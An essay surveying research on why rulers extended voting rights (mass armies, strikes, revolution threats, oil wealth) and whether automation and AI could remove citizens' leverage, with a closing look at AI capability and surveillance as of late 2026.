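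Onorato and colleagues find that great powers' armies grew after 1859, when France first made serious use of railways in a war. Many historians date the mass army from the French Revolution, which in 1793 declared that the whole nation had to help defend France, but the study finds no significant rise in army size after 1789. After 1859, armies at war were larger by about two million men on average, and the share of the population in uniform was about two percentage points higher. That share fell by about the same amount after 1970, when cruise missiles became practical. A state that can hit distant targets precisely may have less use for a huge army, which is also easier to hit.

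Each extra thousand kilometres of railway was associated with about 44,000 more wartime troops. Other research suggests that this was not because governments that wanted large armies built more railways. Governments that faced military threats tended to take over their railways, and those that did then built less new track than private owners. Onorato and colleagues have no similar evidence about missiles, and great powers may have needed fewer soldiers after 1970 because they fought few wars, mostly against much weaker opponents. Russia had plenty of cruise missiles when it invaded Ukraine in 2022, but within seven months it had to call up 300,000 reservists.

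If technology determined how many soldiers a ruler could use, ordinary men could gain leverage without becoming stronger. A French peasant in 1910 was far more useful to his government in a war than his ancestor in 1710.

However, the theory leaves much of the history unexplained. France gave all men the vote in 1848, before its generals relied on railways. Britain passed its three nineteenth-century voting reforms when it had a volunteer army and was not fighting a major European war that required more men. Ticchi and Vindigni accept that fear of revolution and conflicts within the elite explain the British reforms better.

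The right to vote may also have led to larger armies. Onorato and colleagues estimate that democracies at war mobilised about 1.3 percentage points more of their population than other great powers did. This fits the idea that people fight more willingly for a government they have some control over, though democracies may also have fought wars that required more soldiers.

### Conscripts under the Kaiser and the Tsar

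Prussia is a difficult case for the view that mass armies lead to shared power. After Napoleon defeated it in 1806, its government abolished serfdom and created elected town councils. An 1814 law required men to serve three years on active duty, two in the reserve and fourteen in the militia. Yet for most of the next century Prussia was an autocracy. From 1849 it divided voters into three classes by the taxes they paid and gave each class equal weight, so a few rich men had as much influence as a great many poor ones.

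Chancellor Otto von Bismarck gave the vote to all men over 25 in northern Germany in 1867, and from 1871 men throughout Germany could vote for the national parliament on the same terms. Ingesson and colleagues treat the 1871 franchise as an example of votes in return for service because it came just after the war with France, but the northern franchise predated that war. The vote also gave conscripts little share in power, because the parliament could not dismiss the chancellor and Prussia controlled the upper chamber.

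Ticchi and Vindigni explain this by geography. Germany had powerful neighbours and few natural barriers, so its elite needed the army's goodwill even in peacetime. This made a promise of benefits credible, and Germany introduced sickness insurance in 1883, accident insurance in 1884 and pensions in 1889. Britain and the United States were safer, so such a promise would have been less credible and their elites had to offer votes. France does not fit this explanation. It was about as exposed as Germany, as the invasions of 1870 and 1914 showed, yet it was a democracy for most of that time. Nobody measured the danger independently either, so it is easy to call the danger extreme in Germany and moderate in Britain after seeing what happened.

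The end of the German monarchy supports both mechanisms. In 1917, when the army badly needed its soldiers' goodwill, the Kaiser tried to bargain by promising to reform the Prussian voting system after the war. But Germans got an effective democracy only after defeat in 1918, when sailors and soldiers mutinied and the Kaiser fled. Ticchi and Vindigni suggest that he might have kept his promise if Germany had won.

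Russia also changed its army after a defeat. It lost the Crimean War in 1856, freed its serfs in 1861 and made conscription universal in 1874. It had no elected national parliament until 1906, after a revolution had forced the Tsar to concede one. In 1917 conscripts in the capital refused to keep firing on crowds and joined them, which brought down the monarchy within days. This was the danger Aristotle had described, but the mutiny did not lead to lasting shared power. The Bolsheviks closed the elected assembly in January 1918, raised a conscript army of millions and ruled as a dictatorship.

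Governments can also get soldiers to fight by making refusal more dangerous. In 1942 Stalin ordered his armies to place detachments behind unreliable units and shoot men who panicked and fled. A soldier in that position, like a slave, is very useful but has little leverage. In its war against Ukraine, Russia has combined punishment with large cash payments to volunteers but has offered no new political rights.

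### Votes for women

Women's suffrage is an important test of the claim that men won the vote only by fighting or threatening to fight. Few governments conscripted women, and none had to fear an army of them, so the claim makes it hard to explain why women have the vote.

Ticchi and Vindigni extend the bargain to war work. Women replaced men in factories during the First World War, and some American suffragists threatened to do less for the war effort if they did not get the vote. In 1918 President Woodrow Wilson told the Senate that women's suffrage was "essential to the successful prosecution" of the war. The Nineteenth Amendment gave American women the vote in 1920. Ingesson and colleagues likewise think that women's support for the war effort was the main reason Britain included some of them in its 1918 reform. Their statistical check covers only reforms that gave the vote to women alone,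 so it does not contradict this view.

The details of the British reform do not fit well with the idea that women got the vote in exchange for war work. Women had to be over 30 and meet a property qualification. Parliament did not want women to be a majority of voters, and the limits it chose excluded many of the women who had been most useful to the war effort, including young women who had filled shells in munitions factories.

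Other countries fit even less well. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 and Australia in 1902, without any war on that scale. Ticchi and Vindigni list Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden among the countries that adopted universal suffrage between 1915 and 1919, but all three stayed neutral in the First World War. French women did much of the war work between 1914 and 1918 but did not get the vote until 1944.

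Military need may have sped up women's suffrage in some countries, but it was clearly not necessary. In 1971 about two thirds of the men who voted in a Swiss referendum agreed to let women vote in national elections. Switzerland had compulsory military service for men, had not fought a foreign war since 1815, and faced no imminent invasion. Swiss women could not have forced the men to agree. The men had wives and daughters, they had heard the arguments for decades, and nearly every other country in Europe had already let women vote.

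### Democracies without conscription

The right to vote does not seem to depend on a continuing need for soldiers, because poorer men kept it in several countries that ended conscription. Britain called up its last conscripts in 1960, the United States ended its draft in 1973, and France and Spain stopped conscripting people in 2001. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and has been a democracy ever since.

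These cases are strong evidence that democracies can survive without mass armies, though mass armies may still have helped to create some of them. Voters can vote against anyone who tries to take the vote away, and they have parties, courts and newspapers that their great-grandfathers lacked. The American South shows that these protections can fail, especially for a minority. Governments have also continued to need people who no longer serve as soldiers, because those people still work and pay taxes.

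## Workers' bargaining power and the right to vote

Being needed for work gives people leverage only if they can stop working. One weaver in a mill of 200 has very little leverage. If each weaver adds $5 a day to the owner's profit, a weaver who stays at home costs him at most $5 a day, and nothing if an unemployed weaver can take the job. If all 200 stay at home, the owner loses $1,000 a day and will struggle to find so many replacements. But each weaver has to trust the others to stay out too, and they all lose their wages while they strike, so a mill owner with savings can often hold out longer than families who have none.

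### Strikes, chokepoints and leaving

Some workers can do damage far out of proportion to their numbers by striking. In the late nineteenth century, factories, trains and steamships ran on coal, which came from a few districts along a few railway lines. The political theorist Timothy Mitchell argued in *Carbon Democracy* (2011) that this helped European workers win the vote, because miners, railwaymen and dockers could together stop much of a national economy. In October 1905 a railway strike spread across the Russian Empire, and some of the Tsar's ministers had to travel to his palace by boat. Within two weeks the Tsar promised an elected parliament.

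A government that knows about a chokepoint can prepare for it. Before the British miners' strike of 1984–85, Margaret Thatcher's government built up large stocks of coal at power stations. Britain avoided power cuts, and after a year the miners went back to work without an agreement.

A worker who can leave for another employer, or for unoccupied land, does not need others to join him. The economic historians Stanley Engerman and Kenneth Sokoloff argue that the new western states of the United States gave the vote to nearly all white men partly because they were short of people and wanted to attract settlers. Leaving could also weaken the pressure for reform, since the most discontented people may be the first to go. In Sweden, emigration seems to have had the opposite effect. Mounir Karadja and Erik Prawitz found in 2019 that places that had lost more people to America later had more union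 members and spent more on welfare. Employers there may have treated workers better because they knew the workers could emigrate too.

### The Belgian suffrage strikes

Belgium had many miners and factory workers, and its dense railway network helped strikes spread quickly. Until 1893, only men who paid a minimum amount of direct tax could vote. According to Janet Polasky's *The Democratic Socialism of Emile Vandervelde*, the Belgian socialists were the first party in Europe to use general strikes for a political goal.

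The government first responded to unrest with social reform. After soldiers killed strikers during riots in the industrial south in 1886, the conservative government opened an inquiry into working conditions. *The Transforming Impact of Collective Action* describes such gestures as forerunners of a programme of social legislation, but they did not include the vote. In May 1891 more than 100,000 workers went on strike, and after three weeks parliament agreed to consider changing the constitution.

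On 11 April 1893 the Belgian parliament rejected universal suffrage for men, and the Belgian Workers' Party called a general strike. About 200,000 people stopped work. Miners cut telegraph lines and built barricades, and the security forces killed at least 13 people. On 17 April the party's leaders, including Emile Vandervelde, met a sympathetic member of parliament and offered to end the strike if parliament abolished the tax requirement for voting. The next day parliament gave the vote to all men over 25, with one or two extra votes for some of them, such as property owners and men with higher education.

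The party called two more general strikes to get rid of the extra votes.

| Dates | Strikers | Demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–18 April 1893 | about 200,000 | The vote for all men | The vote for all men over 25, with extra votes for some |
| 14–20 April 1902 | at least 300,000 | One vote for each man | None |
| 14–24 April 1913 | up to 400,000 | One vote for each man | A commission to study the question |

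In 1902 parliament refused on the fifth day of the strike. That evening the civil guard fired on a procession in Louvain and killed six people, and the party soon gave up. Vandervelde said the real enemy had been the army's six thousand bayonets. The party spent months preparing the 1913 strike. Workers saved money, families sent children away from the industrial districts, and the organisers put on concerts and museum visits to keep the strikers out of trouble. Parliament agreed to the commission, but it also condemned general strikes.

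The number of strikers doubled between 1893 and 1913, but the concessions became smaller. One reason may be that the 1893 reform did little harm to the people who granted it. At the election of 1894, about 850,000 men had one vote each, and about 520,000 older, richer or better-educated men had two or three. This minority held about 60% of the votes. The socialists won 28 seats, but the Catholic Party kept its majority. Abolishing the extra votes would have put that majority at risk. In terms of the rule p × L > C, the strikes of 1902 and 1913 threatened a larger loss (L) than the 1893 strike, but the harm from giving way (C) had also grown.

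Fear is another possible explanation. *The Result of the Belgian Mass Strikes*, a socialist article from the time, argued that the 1893 strike had frightened the propertied class into granting the vote, and that an even larger strike in 1902 did not have the same effect. The Polish-born revolutionary Rosa Luxemburg complained that the careful planning of the 1913 strike had removed the shock that made a strike dangerous.

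Scholars disagree about how much the violence mattered. Polasky writes that it made parliament reconsider in 1893, while the Global Nonviolent Action Database credits the work stoppages and mass demonstrations. The 1902 strike was also violent and achieved nothing, so violence alone was not enough. A peaceful strike by 400,000 workers did not win equal votes either. Belgian men got equal votes in 1919, after a world war, a German occupation and a revolution in neighbouring Germany.

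### Why elites gave votes and not just money

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, elites give workers the vote instead of money when workers cannot trust them to keep paying once the threat of revolution has passed. A simple example, which ignores interest and impatience, shows how often the threat must return for money alone to satisfy the workers.

Suppose the elite can afford to pay the workers 20 a year, but will pay only in years when the workers are able to revolt. If the workers are able to revolt one year in four, they can expect an average of 20 ÷ 4 = 5 a year. If a revolt would bring them 8 a year, they will turn down the money and revolt. With the vote, the workers can tax the elite every year and receive 20, which is more than they would get from a revolt. The elite would lose everything in a revolt, so they give the workers the vote.

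Now suppose the workers can revolt every second year. They can expect 10 a year without the vote, which is more than 8, so they accept the money. The elite pay 10 a year on average instead of 20 and stay in power. The dividing line is 8 ÷ 20, or 40% of years. If the workers can revolt more often than that, the elite can delay giving them the vote.

When inequality is greater, workers would gain more by seizing the elite's wealth, so they will accept money instead of the vote only if they can threaten revolt more often. If a revolt would bring them 12 a year, workers who can threaten one every second year will no longer accept money, and the elite have to offer the vote. If it would bring them 25, even the vote would not satisfy them. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that revolutions are hardest to prevent where democracy would do little for the poor.

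They suggest that South Korea and Taiwan avoided democracy for decades because early land reforms had made them fairly equal. When communists nearby held power or were close to it, South Korea redistributed about half of its farmland and Taiwan about a quarter. But a farm is also much harder to take back than a pension, so these governments may have found a way to make a lasting promise without giving anyone the vote. The example does not allow for this possibility.

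The example also assumes that the elite cannot put down a revolt. Suppose instead that they can, at a cost of 60 each time. If a revolt threatens one year in four, this costs them an average of 15 a year, less than the 20 they would pay under democracy, so they use force. The Belgian government seems to have made roughly this choice in 1902. The elite would prefer to give workers the vote only if each crackdown cost more than 80.

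Other assumptions are harder to defend. In the original model, anyone who stays at home gets nothing from a revolt, so nobody is tempted to let others take the risks. Real revolutionaries cannot easily exclude such people from a new constitution. The vote is also less permanent than the model assumes. France gave all men the vote after the revolution of 1848, and a law of 1850 took it away from 2.8 million of them. The Tsar dissolved his new parliament in 1907, once he had restored order, and rewrote the electoral law so that the votes of peasants and workers counted for less. Both governments took back some of what they had granted, at least for a time, as they could have done with a pension. Acemoglu and Robinson also published a correction to the paper in 2018, so the exact conditions in the original proof are not reliable.

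Britain's first reform, the 1832 Reform Act, fits the model poorly because it left the country with only 813,000 voters in a population of about 24 million. In the model, giving the vote to a few more people is useless unless the poor become the majority of voters, because otherwise nobody can force the elite to keep paying. A more likely explanation is that the reform split a dangerous coalition. Middle-class radicals could have led a revolution, and most of the poor would have found it hard to organise one without them. By giving the vote to shopkeepers, the elite could greatly reduce the chance of a successful revolt while giving up fairly little.

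### Tests of the threat of revolution

When the prime minister, Earl Grey, introduced the 1832 reform, he told parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". Grey was trying to persuade landowners to vote for something they disliked, so he had reason to talk about revolution whether or not he expected one. His remark is often quoted as proof that fear drove the reform, but it is therefore inconclusive, and several researchers have looked for other ways to measure the threat of revolution.

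In *Conquered or Granted?* (2009), the political scientist Adam Przeworski used worldwide data going back to the beginning of representative institutions, along with what politicians said at the time, to conclude that poorer men mostly gained the vote in response to revolutionary threats. But according to Aidt and Jensen's *Workers of the World, Unite!* (2014), his statistical test of the threat covers only the period after the First World War, when many European men could already vote. The test also uses the simple correlation between unrest and reform, which could have arisen because countries that were growing richer or more urban had more of both.

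Aidt and Jensen used revolutions abroad to measure the threat of revolution at home. They reason that neither a government nor its opponents know whether a revolution would succeed, so when one succeeds in a neighboring country, both sides conclude that it could happen to them too. A revolution in France is also less likely than a riot in Copenhagen to be a result of Danish politics.

They recorded 42 revolutionary events in Europe between 1820 and 1938 and used the 16 largest in their main analysis. To count, an event had to involve at least two armed groups with substantial popular support, each controlling an important part of the state for a month or more. They compared these events with changes in the franchise in samples of 12 and 21 countries. In some versions, they gave more weight to events in nearby countries or in countries with related languages.

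One additional event was associated with a two-percentage-point rise in the share of men who could vote in neighbouring countries and a 75% increase in the odds of a reform. If a country had a 4% chance of reform in an ordinary year, this would raise the chance to about 7%. Aidt and Jensen adjusted for national income, education, war and other influences. They estimated that unmeasured differences between countries would have to matter at least 2.5 times as much as the measured ones to explain the whole result.

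This is good evidence that revolutions abroad made reform more likely, though ideas may have spread along with the fear.

A 2015 study of the Reform Act by the economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck gives more direct evidence of fear. In the autumn of 1830, farm labourers in southern and eastern England began burning haystacks and smashing the threshing machines that were taking away their winter work. These "Swing riots" took place between the general elections of 1830 and 1831. Aidt and Franck counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies and compared the counts with the 1831 results. Candidates who supported reform won a larger share of the seats where there had been more riots nearby. Most voters were well off, and they had just seen their neighbours' barns on fire. News and ideas reached all these places, so the local differences are hard to explain without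 fear, although sympathy for hungry labourers could also have moved some voters.

This evidence does not show that workers got the vote because employers needed them. There were more farm labourers than farmers wanted to hire, and the Swing rioters had leverage because they could start fires. The events Aidt and Jensen studied were armed struggles, not strikes. In 2007 Wonik Kim tested the effect of strikes directly, using data on 12 Western European countries from 1880 to the Second World War, and found that they were linked to franchise reform. According to Aidt and Jensen, the link does not hold after controlling for lasting differences between countries and for events that affected all of them in the same year.

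The best evidence on industrial workers comes from *Who Revolts?* (2019), by Sirianne Dahlum, Carl Henrik Knutsen and Tore Wig, who recorded which social groups took part in about 200 campaigns against governments around the world between 1900 and 2006. Campaigns dominated by industrial workers or the urban middle class were more likely than others to lead to democracy, and the evidence was stronger for the workers. Peasants far outnumbered industrial workers in many of these countries, so numbers alone cannot explain the difference. Industrial workers can stop production, but they also live close together and often have unions experienced in organising people, and the study cannot easily separate the effects of these advantages.

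*Democracy and the Threat of Revolution* (Naked Capitalism, 2015) summarises much of this research and calls the threat of revolution "one of the causal drivers" of democratisation. That conclusion is reasonable, but it is not a finding about strikes.

### Elites with reasons of their own

The economists Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued in 2004 that an elite might widen the franchise without any threat from people without the vote. When few people can vote, a politician can win by handing out jobs and favours to a small number of them. This becomes too expensive as the electorate grows, and he does better by promising something that everyone can use, such as clean water.

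Suppose that 100 men have the vote and each pays 1 in tax. A party could spend the 100 on a water supply worth 1.5 to each person in the town. But it could also promise the money to 51 of the voters, who would get nearly 2 each and would prefer that to the water. Parties therefore compete with favours, and an average voter gets back only the 1 that he paid. If 300 men have the vote, a majority is 151, and the same 100 would give each of them only about 0.7. The parties then promise water, and the original voters are better off. Most of them would have had good reason to support extending the vote, provided that the new voters did not raise their taxes.

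Lizzeri and Persico applied this theory to nineteenth-century Britain, where fast-growing cities badly needed sewers and clean water, and local spending on public health rose as the franchise widened. The theory explains why some well-off men campaigned for reform. It explains less well why a reform that had been in their interest for years passed just after a wave of riots.

Government spending and revenue fit neither theory perfectly. In *Democratization and the Size of Government*, Aidt and Jensen (2013) found that government spending per person in Western Europe rose with the franchise between 1820 and 1913, but revenue per person did not rise until about 40% of men could vote. Early reforms mostly brought in middle-class voters, who may have wanted cheaper government and fewer patronage jobs for aristocrats' relatives, much as Lizzeri and Persico would expect. The poor could use the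 vote to secure regular payments, as Acemoglu and Robinson suppose, only when enough of them had it. But the revenue pattern may not be causal, and it varied widely between countries.

Rival parties can also widen the franchise to gain an advantage over each other. In 1866 British Conservatives helped to defeat a modest Liberal reform bill. A year later, in office without a majority, they passed a more generous one, which increased the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. They hoped to win over some of the new voters and deny the Liberals a victory. Between the two bills, crowds demanding reform had fought the police in Hyde Park, so supporters of the threat theory can also cite this case.

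Women's suffrage fits the party explanation best. Przeworski found that women, unlike poorer men, mostly gained the vote because of electoral considerations. Teele (2020) reports in *Women & the Vote* that 44% of the countries that enfranchised women did so gradually, after some men already had the vote. In these countries, politicians in close contests supported reform if they expected women to vote for their party.

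Belgian women joined the socialists' strikes and demonstrations, and the party's programme promised them the vote. But many of the party's leaders thought that women would vote as their priests told them, and in 1901 the party dropped the demand in return for an alliance with the Liberals. Women had added to the movement's leverage, but the men who led it decided what to ask for. Belgian women could not vote in national elections on the same terms as men until 1948.

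### Scarce labour and serfdom

The economist Evsey Domar pointed out in *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970) that workers have often been treated worst where labour was scarce. Being needed is therefore not enough to ensure that workers are treated well.

Suppose a peasant family can produce 100 a year on land that anyone may take. A landowner who wants to hire the family has to offer at least 100, so if they produce the same amount on his land, he makes nothing. If other people own all the land and the family could earn only 40 elsewhere, he can pay them 40 and keep 60. Where land is free, he can get the 60 only by stopping the family from leaving, which is profitable if guards and slave-catchers cost him less than 60. Domar concluded that a society can have any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work, but never all three.

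His main example was Russia. In the sixteenth century it conquered huge territories to the south and east, and peasants began to move there. The Tsar needed landowners to serve in his cavalry, and the landowners needed peasants to support them. The government gradually restricted the peasants' right to move, and a law code of 1649 tied them to their lords permanently and let the lords reclaim runaways no matter how long ago they had fled. The peasants lost their freedom partly because they were hard to replace. In the American South, too, land was plentiful and free workers were expensive, and planters bought slaves. The same shortage of people that encouraged western states to offer settlers the vote made slavery profitable for the planters.

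A shortage of labour does not always lead to serfdom. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of the English population in 1348–49. Parliament tried to hold wages down and stop labourers from moving, but landowners who were short of workers took in one another's runaways and paid them more. By 1500 serfdom had almost disappeared from England. Domar recognised that his theory alone could not explain why western Europe had not responded to the shortage with serfdom, as Russia had.

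Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky offered a way to reconcile these cases in *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011). When labor is scarce, each worker is more valuable, so an employer gains more by forcing him to work, but the worker also has better chances elsewhere and is harder to hold. Which effect is stronger depends largely on whether he can reach another employer who will take him in. English villeins often could, but Russian peasants found it harder once the state was helping their lords look for them.

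In the rule p × L > C, scarcity raises L, but it also raises how much a ruler will spend to lower p. Workers therefore also need a way to refuse, such as a legal union or somewhere else to go.

South Africa's gold mines depended on Black labour throughout the twentieth century, but the workers' ability to withhold that labour changed. When tens of thousands of Black miners went on strike in 1946, the police killed at least nine and drove the rest back to work within a week, so the workers gained almost nothing even though the mines needed them. Pass laws limited where Black people could live and look for work, and the government did not recognise their unions until 1979. By the late 1980s those unions had hundreds of thousands of members and could shut down mines and factories across the country. In 1994 South Africa held its first election in which all adults could vote. Foreign sanctions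 and the end of the Cold War had also put pressure on the government, so it is hard to say how much the strikes contributed.

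## Rulers who need neither soldiers nor workers

South Africa's mines could not run without Black miners, but an oil industry can make a country rich with very few workers. Saudi Arabia's national oil company employs about 75,000 people in a country of more than 30 million, and it has long supplied most of the government's revenue. Political scientists call such a country a rentier state, because its government relies mainly on income such as oil revenue and collects little tax on its people's work. No government can yet do without its people, but rentier states come closest. If rulers share power because they need people, the rulers of these states should share less of it.

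### Does oil prevent democracy?

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross scored 113 countries from 0 to 10 for how democratic they were between 1971 and 1997. He allowed for differences in income, religion and how democratic each country had been five years earlier. Countries that depended more on exports of oil and other fuels became less democratic. Oil would lower the score of a country as dependent on it as Kuwait by about 1.5 points. Exports of food and other farm products did not have this effect. This fits the idea that people have more power when their rulers need them, because farming employs many more people for the same value of exports, and the profits mostly go to private owners instead of the government.

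Ross tested several explanations. A government with oil can keep taxes low, so people have less reason to ask what it does with their money. It can also buy support with jobs and favours, or spend more on its army. When he added taxes to the calculation, the estimated effect of oil fell by 17%. Adding government spending reduced it by 7%, and adding military spending reduced it by 6%. Most of the effect remained unexplained.

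Oil countries may also differ from others in ways nobody has measured, so a stricter method compares each country with itself at different times. Ross reported in a footnote that oil had no significant effect when he did this. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo did the same with data from 1800 to 2006 and also found no sign that oil hindered democracy.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reexamined the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, so the first century of data could show little about oil's effect. Until the 1970s, a few Western companies took most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Then governments nationalised the industry and took the profits themselves. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers became democratic at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, other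 countries became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers, and at about five times the rate of those producing at least $500 worth of oil per person. In 2017 Ranjit Lall, who handled gaps in the data differently, also found that oil hindered democracy only after the nationalisations. The timing makes sense, because oil can free a ruler from depending on his people only if he receives the money.

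Smith and Waldner disagree in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*. They argue that any such effect is almost entirely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that even there it comes from a bias in which countries survive to enter the data. Without oil, a small Gulf sheikhdom might have become part of a larger neighbour. The data would then include the sheikhdoms that had oil, as oil-rich autocracies, but omit similar places that had none. After correcting for this, Smith and Waldner find no general tendency for oil to block democracy. Mexico and Indonesia, both major oil producers under long-lived authoritarian governments, became democracies around the end of the twentieth century.

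Oil-producing countries have tended to become more democratic after their production declined. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) examines 36 countries whose production peaked and then fell for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them had become more democratic. Democracy was also spreading elsewhere for much of this time, but even relative to the trend among oil producers, these countries had gained about 9 points on a 100-point democracy scale after 15 years. Government revenue fell and pro-democracy protests increased. Politicians are unlikely to have planned reforms around the peak, because its exact timing is hard to predict.

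The results don't show why these governments changed. A ruler whose oil is running out needs taxpayers more, but also has less money to pay soldiers. Automation would separate these effects, because a ruler with productive machines could stop needing taxpayers and have more money than ever.

Schmoll and Swenson write in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse* that scholars still do not agree that oil harms democracy in general, but that there is substantial evidence that large oil wealth stabilises authoritarian rule. The second claim is much narrower, since oil may help a dictator stay in power without turning a democracy into a dictatorship.

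Norway is the standard example of a country that has remained a democracy after finding oil. All Norwegian adults could vote by 1913, more than fifty years before the country found its large offshore oilfields. Ross noted that large oil discoveries did not seem to harm democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States. The University of Sussex's *Resource curse or resource blessing* describes a study of 1,255 leaders in 158 countries, which found that giant oil discoveries made leaders less likely to lose office only where democracy was weak. Guyana is a newer case. Swenson and Schmoll's *Ballots over Barrels* finds that oil has not fundamentally changed politics there, though production began only in 2019.

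Norway is a weak test of what automation would do, however, because its government never stopped needing Norwegians, who do most of the country's work and pay high taxes. Kuwait is closer to the automated case. About two thirds of its residents are foreigners, who do much of the work and cannot vote. Kuwait depends on foreign workers as a group, but the government can deport any who go on strike and admit others to replace them.

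Even a rentier state needs people to pump the oil and guard the palace. The Shah of Iran had enormous oil revenues, but in late 1978 his oil workers went on strike and exports almost stopped. In February 1979 the army declared itself neutral, and his government fell. Automated oilfields and soldiers could not have gone on strike or declared themselves neutral.

### The argument from automation

The fear that automation will end shared power rests on an argument with four premises:

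1. Rulers share power mainly because they need many people to work, pay taxes and fight, or because they fear a revolt.
2. Machines will be able to do nearly all of this work more cheaply than people.
3. People whom nobody needs cannot put pressure on a ruler by refusing to work or fight, and automated police will make revolt hopeless.
4. Rulers under no pressure will sooner or later stop sharing power.
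5. Widespread automation will therefore probably end shared power.

The rule p × L > C shows how large the change could be. Suppose a general strike would cause a government a loss of 100 and has a 0.3 chance of success, so the strikers' leverage is 30. If machines do most of the work, the same strike might cause a loss of only 10. If automated surveillance also cuts its chance of success to 0.1, the leverage falls to 1. The government would then refuse any demand if granting it meant a loss of more than 1.

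Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, made an influential version of the argument in 2021. He drew on Acemoglu and Robinson's theory that elites concede democracy when they fear revolt more than voters. Landowners had much to fear from voters, because a government can easily divide an estate among peasants. Factory owners had less to fear, because dividing a car factory would ruin it and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. They also benefit from schools that voters want. Industry also brought workers together in cities, where they could organise, and governments came to rely on mass armies.

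Garfinkel thought automation would reverse most of this. Strikes and draft resistance would become useless, and machines could put down protests. Elites would have more to lose from democracy. If most people lived on welfare payments, they might vote for much more redistribution, and taking money from the owners of machines would no longer disrupt the work of useful employees. He suggested that democracy may flourish only in a "valley" between industrialisation and widespread automation. He thought a major decline in democracy was more likely than not, because dictatorship has been the norm for most of history, but he warned that theories of why democracy spread are very hard to confirm.

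People could lose their share of power without anyone planning a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that states serve their citizens partly because of elections and partly because they need human cooperation to function, and that automation could remove the second reason while elections continue. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to pay for schools or worry about what workers want. Competition between countries adds pressure to automate, since a country that keeps people in jobs that machines do better may fall behind.

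Courts could change in the same way. People who apply a law can soften it. In eighteenth-century England, stealing goods worth 40 shillings from a house carried the death penalty, and juries often valued the goods at 39 shillings to save the thief. If AI systems wrote and applied the law, there might be no jury to do this. *Gradual Disempowerment* adds that the law could become too complicated for people to understand or challenge without help from another AI system.

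von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviewed theories of why democracies arose and survived, and asked which of the causes automation would weaken. The review ranks the automation of labour and rising inequality as the greatest threats. Automated armies and cheaper repression come next, as contributing causes. It also discusses an advantage that democracies have held over dictatorships. Soviet planners could not process enough information to run an economy well from the centre, but AI might let a dictator do so. Of all the advantages that helped democracies, von Knebel considers this one the most likely to disappear.

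A ranking like this is only as good as the theories behind it. The review mostly leaves out revolutions and focuses on reforms that rulers started or helped along, so it may underestimate how much fear of revolt mattered.

### Did rulers share power because they needed people?

The evidence that rulers shared power because they needed soldiers is weak. Conscription was associated with wider voting rights only in wartime, and it did not make dictatorships more likely to become democracies. If mass armies did little to create democracy, replacing them with machines may do little to end it. The evidence that rulers shared power because they needed industrial workers is stronger, but not conclusive.

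Privately owned weapons seem to have mattered even less. Von Knebel finds little correlation between democracy and a heavily armed population. Libyans owned about 15 guns for every 100 people in 2007, but the rebels still needed NATO's air power to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi in 2011.

All of this makes it less likely that democracy depends on any single kind of leverage. But in the past, citizens lost one kind of leverage at a time, and a government that gave up conscription still needed workers and taxpayers. Widespread automation could remove the need for soldiers, workers and taxpayers within a few decades of each other. No democracy has been through that, so we can't infer much from the countries that ended conscription.

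### How much machines do in late 2026

People still do most of the world's work, but AI systems are improving quickly at the part done on computers. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. In *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025), which introduced the test, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

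Even the best of these models would have failed to produce work a client would accept on nearly six in ten projects. The index also leaves out nurses, builders and lorry drivers, who could still bring a country to a halt by refusing to work. Employment has changed much less than the test scores. Call centres are among the workplaces most exposed to chatbots, yet the workforce data firm Revelio Labs found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that they employed only 5.3% fewer people worldwide than at their December 2023 peak.

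The political scientist Erik Gartzke expected knowledge workers to keep their leverage longest in *Democracy and Robots*. Rulers can force prisoners to dig, but they cannot easily force chemists to have good ideas, so rulers who depend on ideas have to offer rewards. This prediction was reasonable when machines mostly replaced physical labor. It is much weaker now that AI systems are improving fastest at writing, programming and mathematics, which may make programmers who go on strike easier to replace than bricklayers.

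Governments have automated surveillance more than combat. *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution* cites a 2019 count that found at least 75 of 176 countries using AI for surveillance. Secret police used to need huge numbers of informants and clerks, but software can now search camera footage, messages and bank records with few people involved. Hacking is also becoming automated. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) that both models had broken into a simulated company network without human help in every completed run, although nobody was defending it.

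Armies still need people. The American Replicator programme aimed to field thousands of autonomous systems, but these need mechanics, fuel and someone to decide where to send them. By 2025, drones were causing a large share of casualties in Ukraine, yet both sides still had hundreds of thousands of soldiers in the field. As of December 2026, a government that lost the cooperation of most of its people would soon be in serious trouble. The replacement of nearly everyone by machines is a forecast, and the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% makes it more plausible for office workers than for soldiers or plumbers.

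### Soldiers and police who refuse

Soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd even if the government does not need the people in it. This gives some protection to people who cannot strike because they do no paid work, such as pensioners. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes two ways in which human security forces restrain a government. Individual soldiers and police officers can disobey an order. And if a government badly mistreats the people from whom it recruits them, it risks a coup, or its forces may stand aside while others overthrow it.

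In February 1986, President Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines sent troops against rebel officers in Manila. Huge crowds blocked the road, and nuns knelt in front of the armoured vehicles. The soldiers did not fire. More and more units changed sides, and Marcos fled the country within four days.

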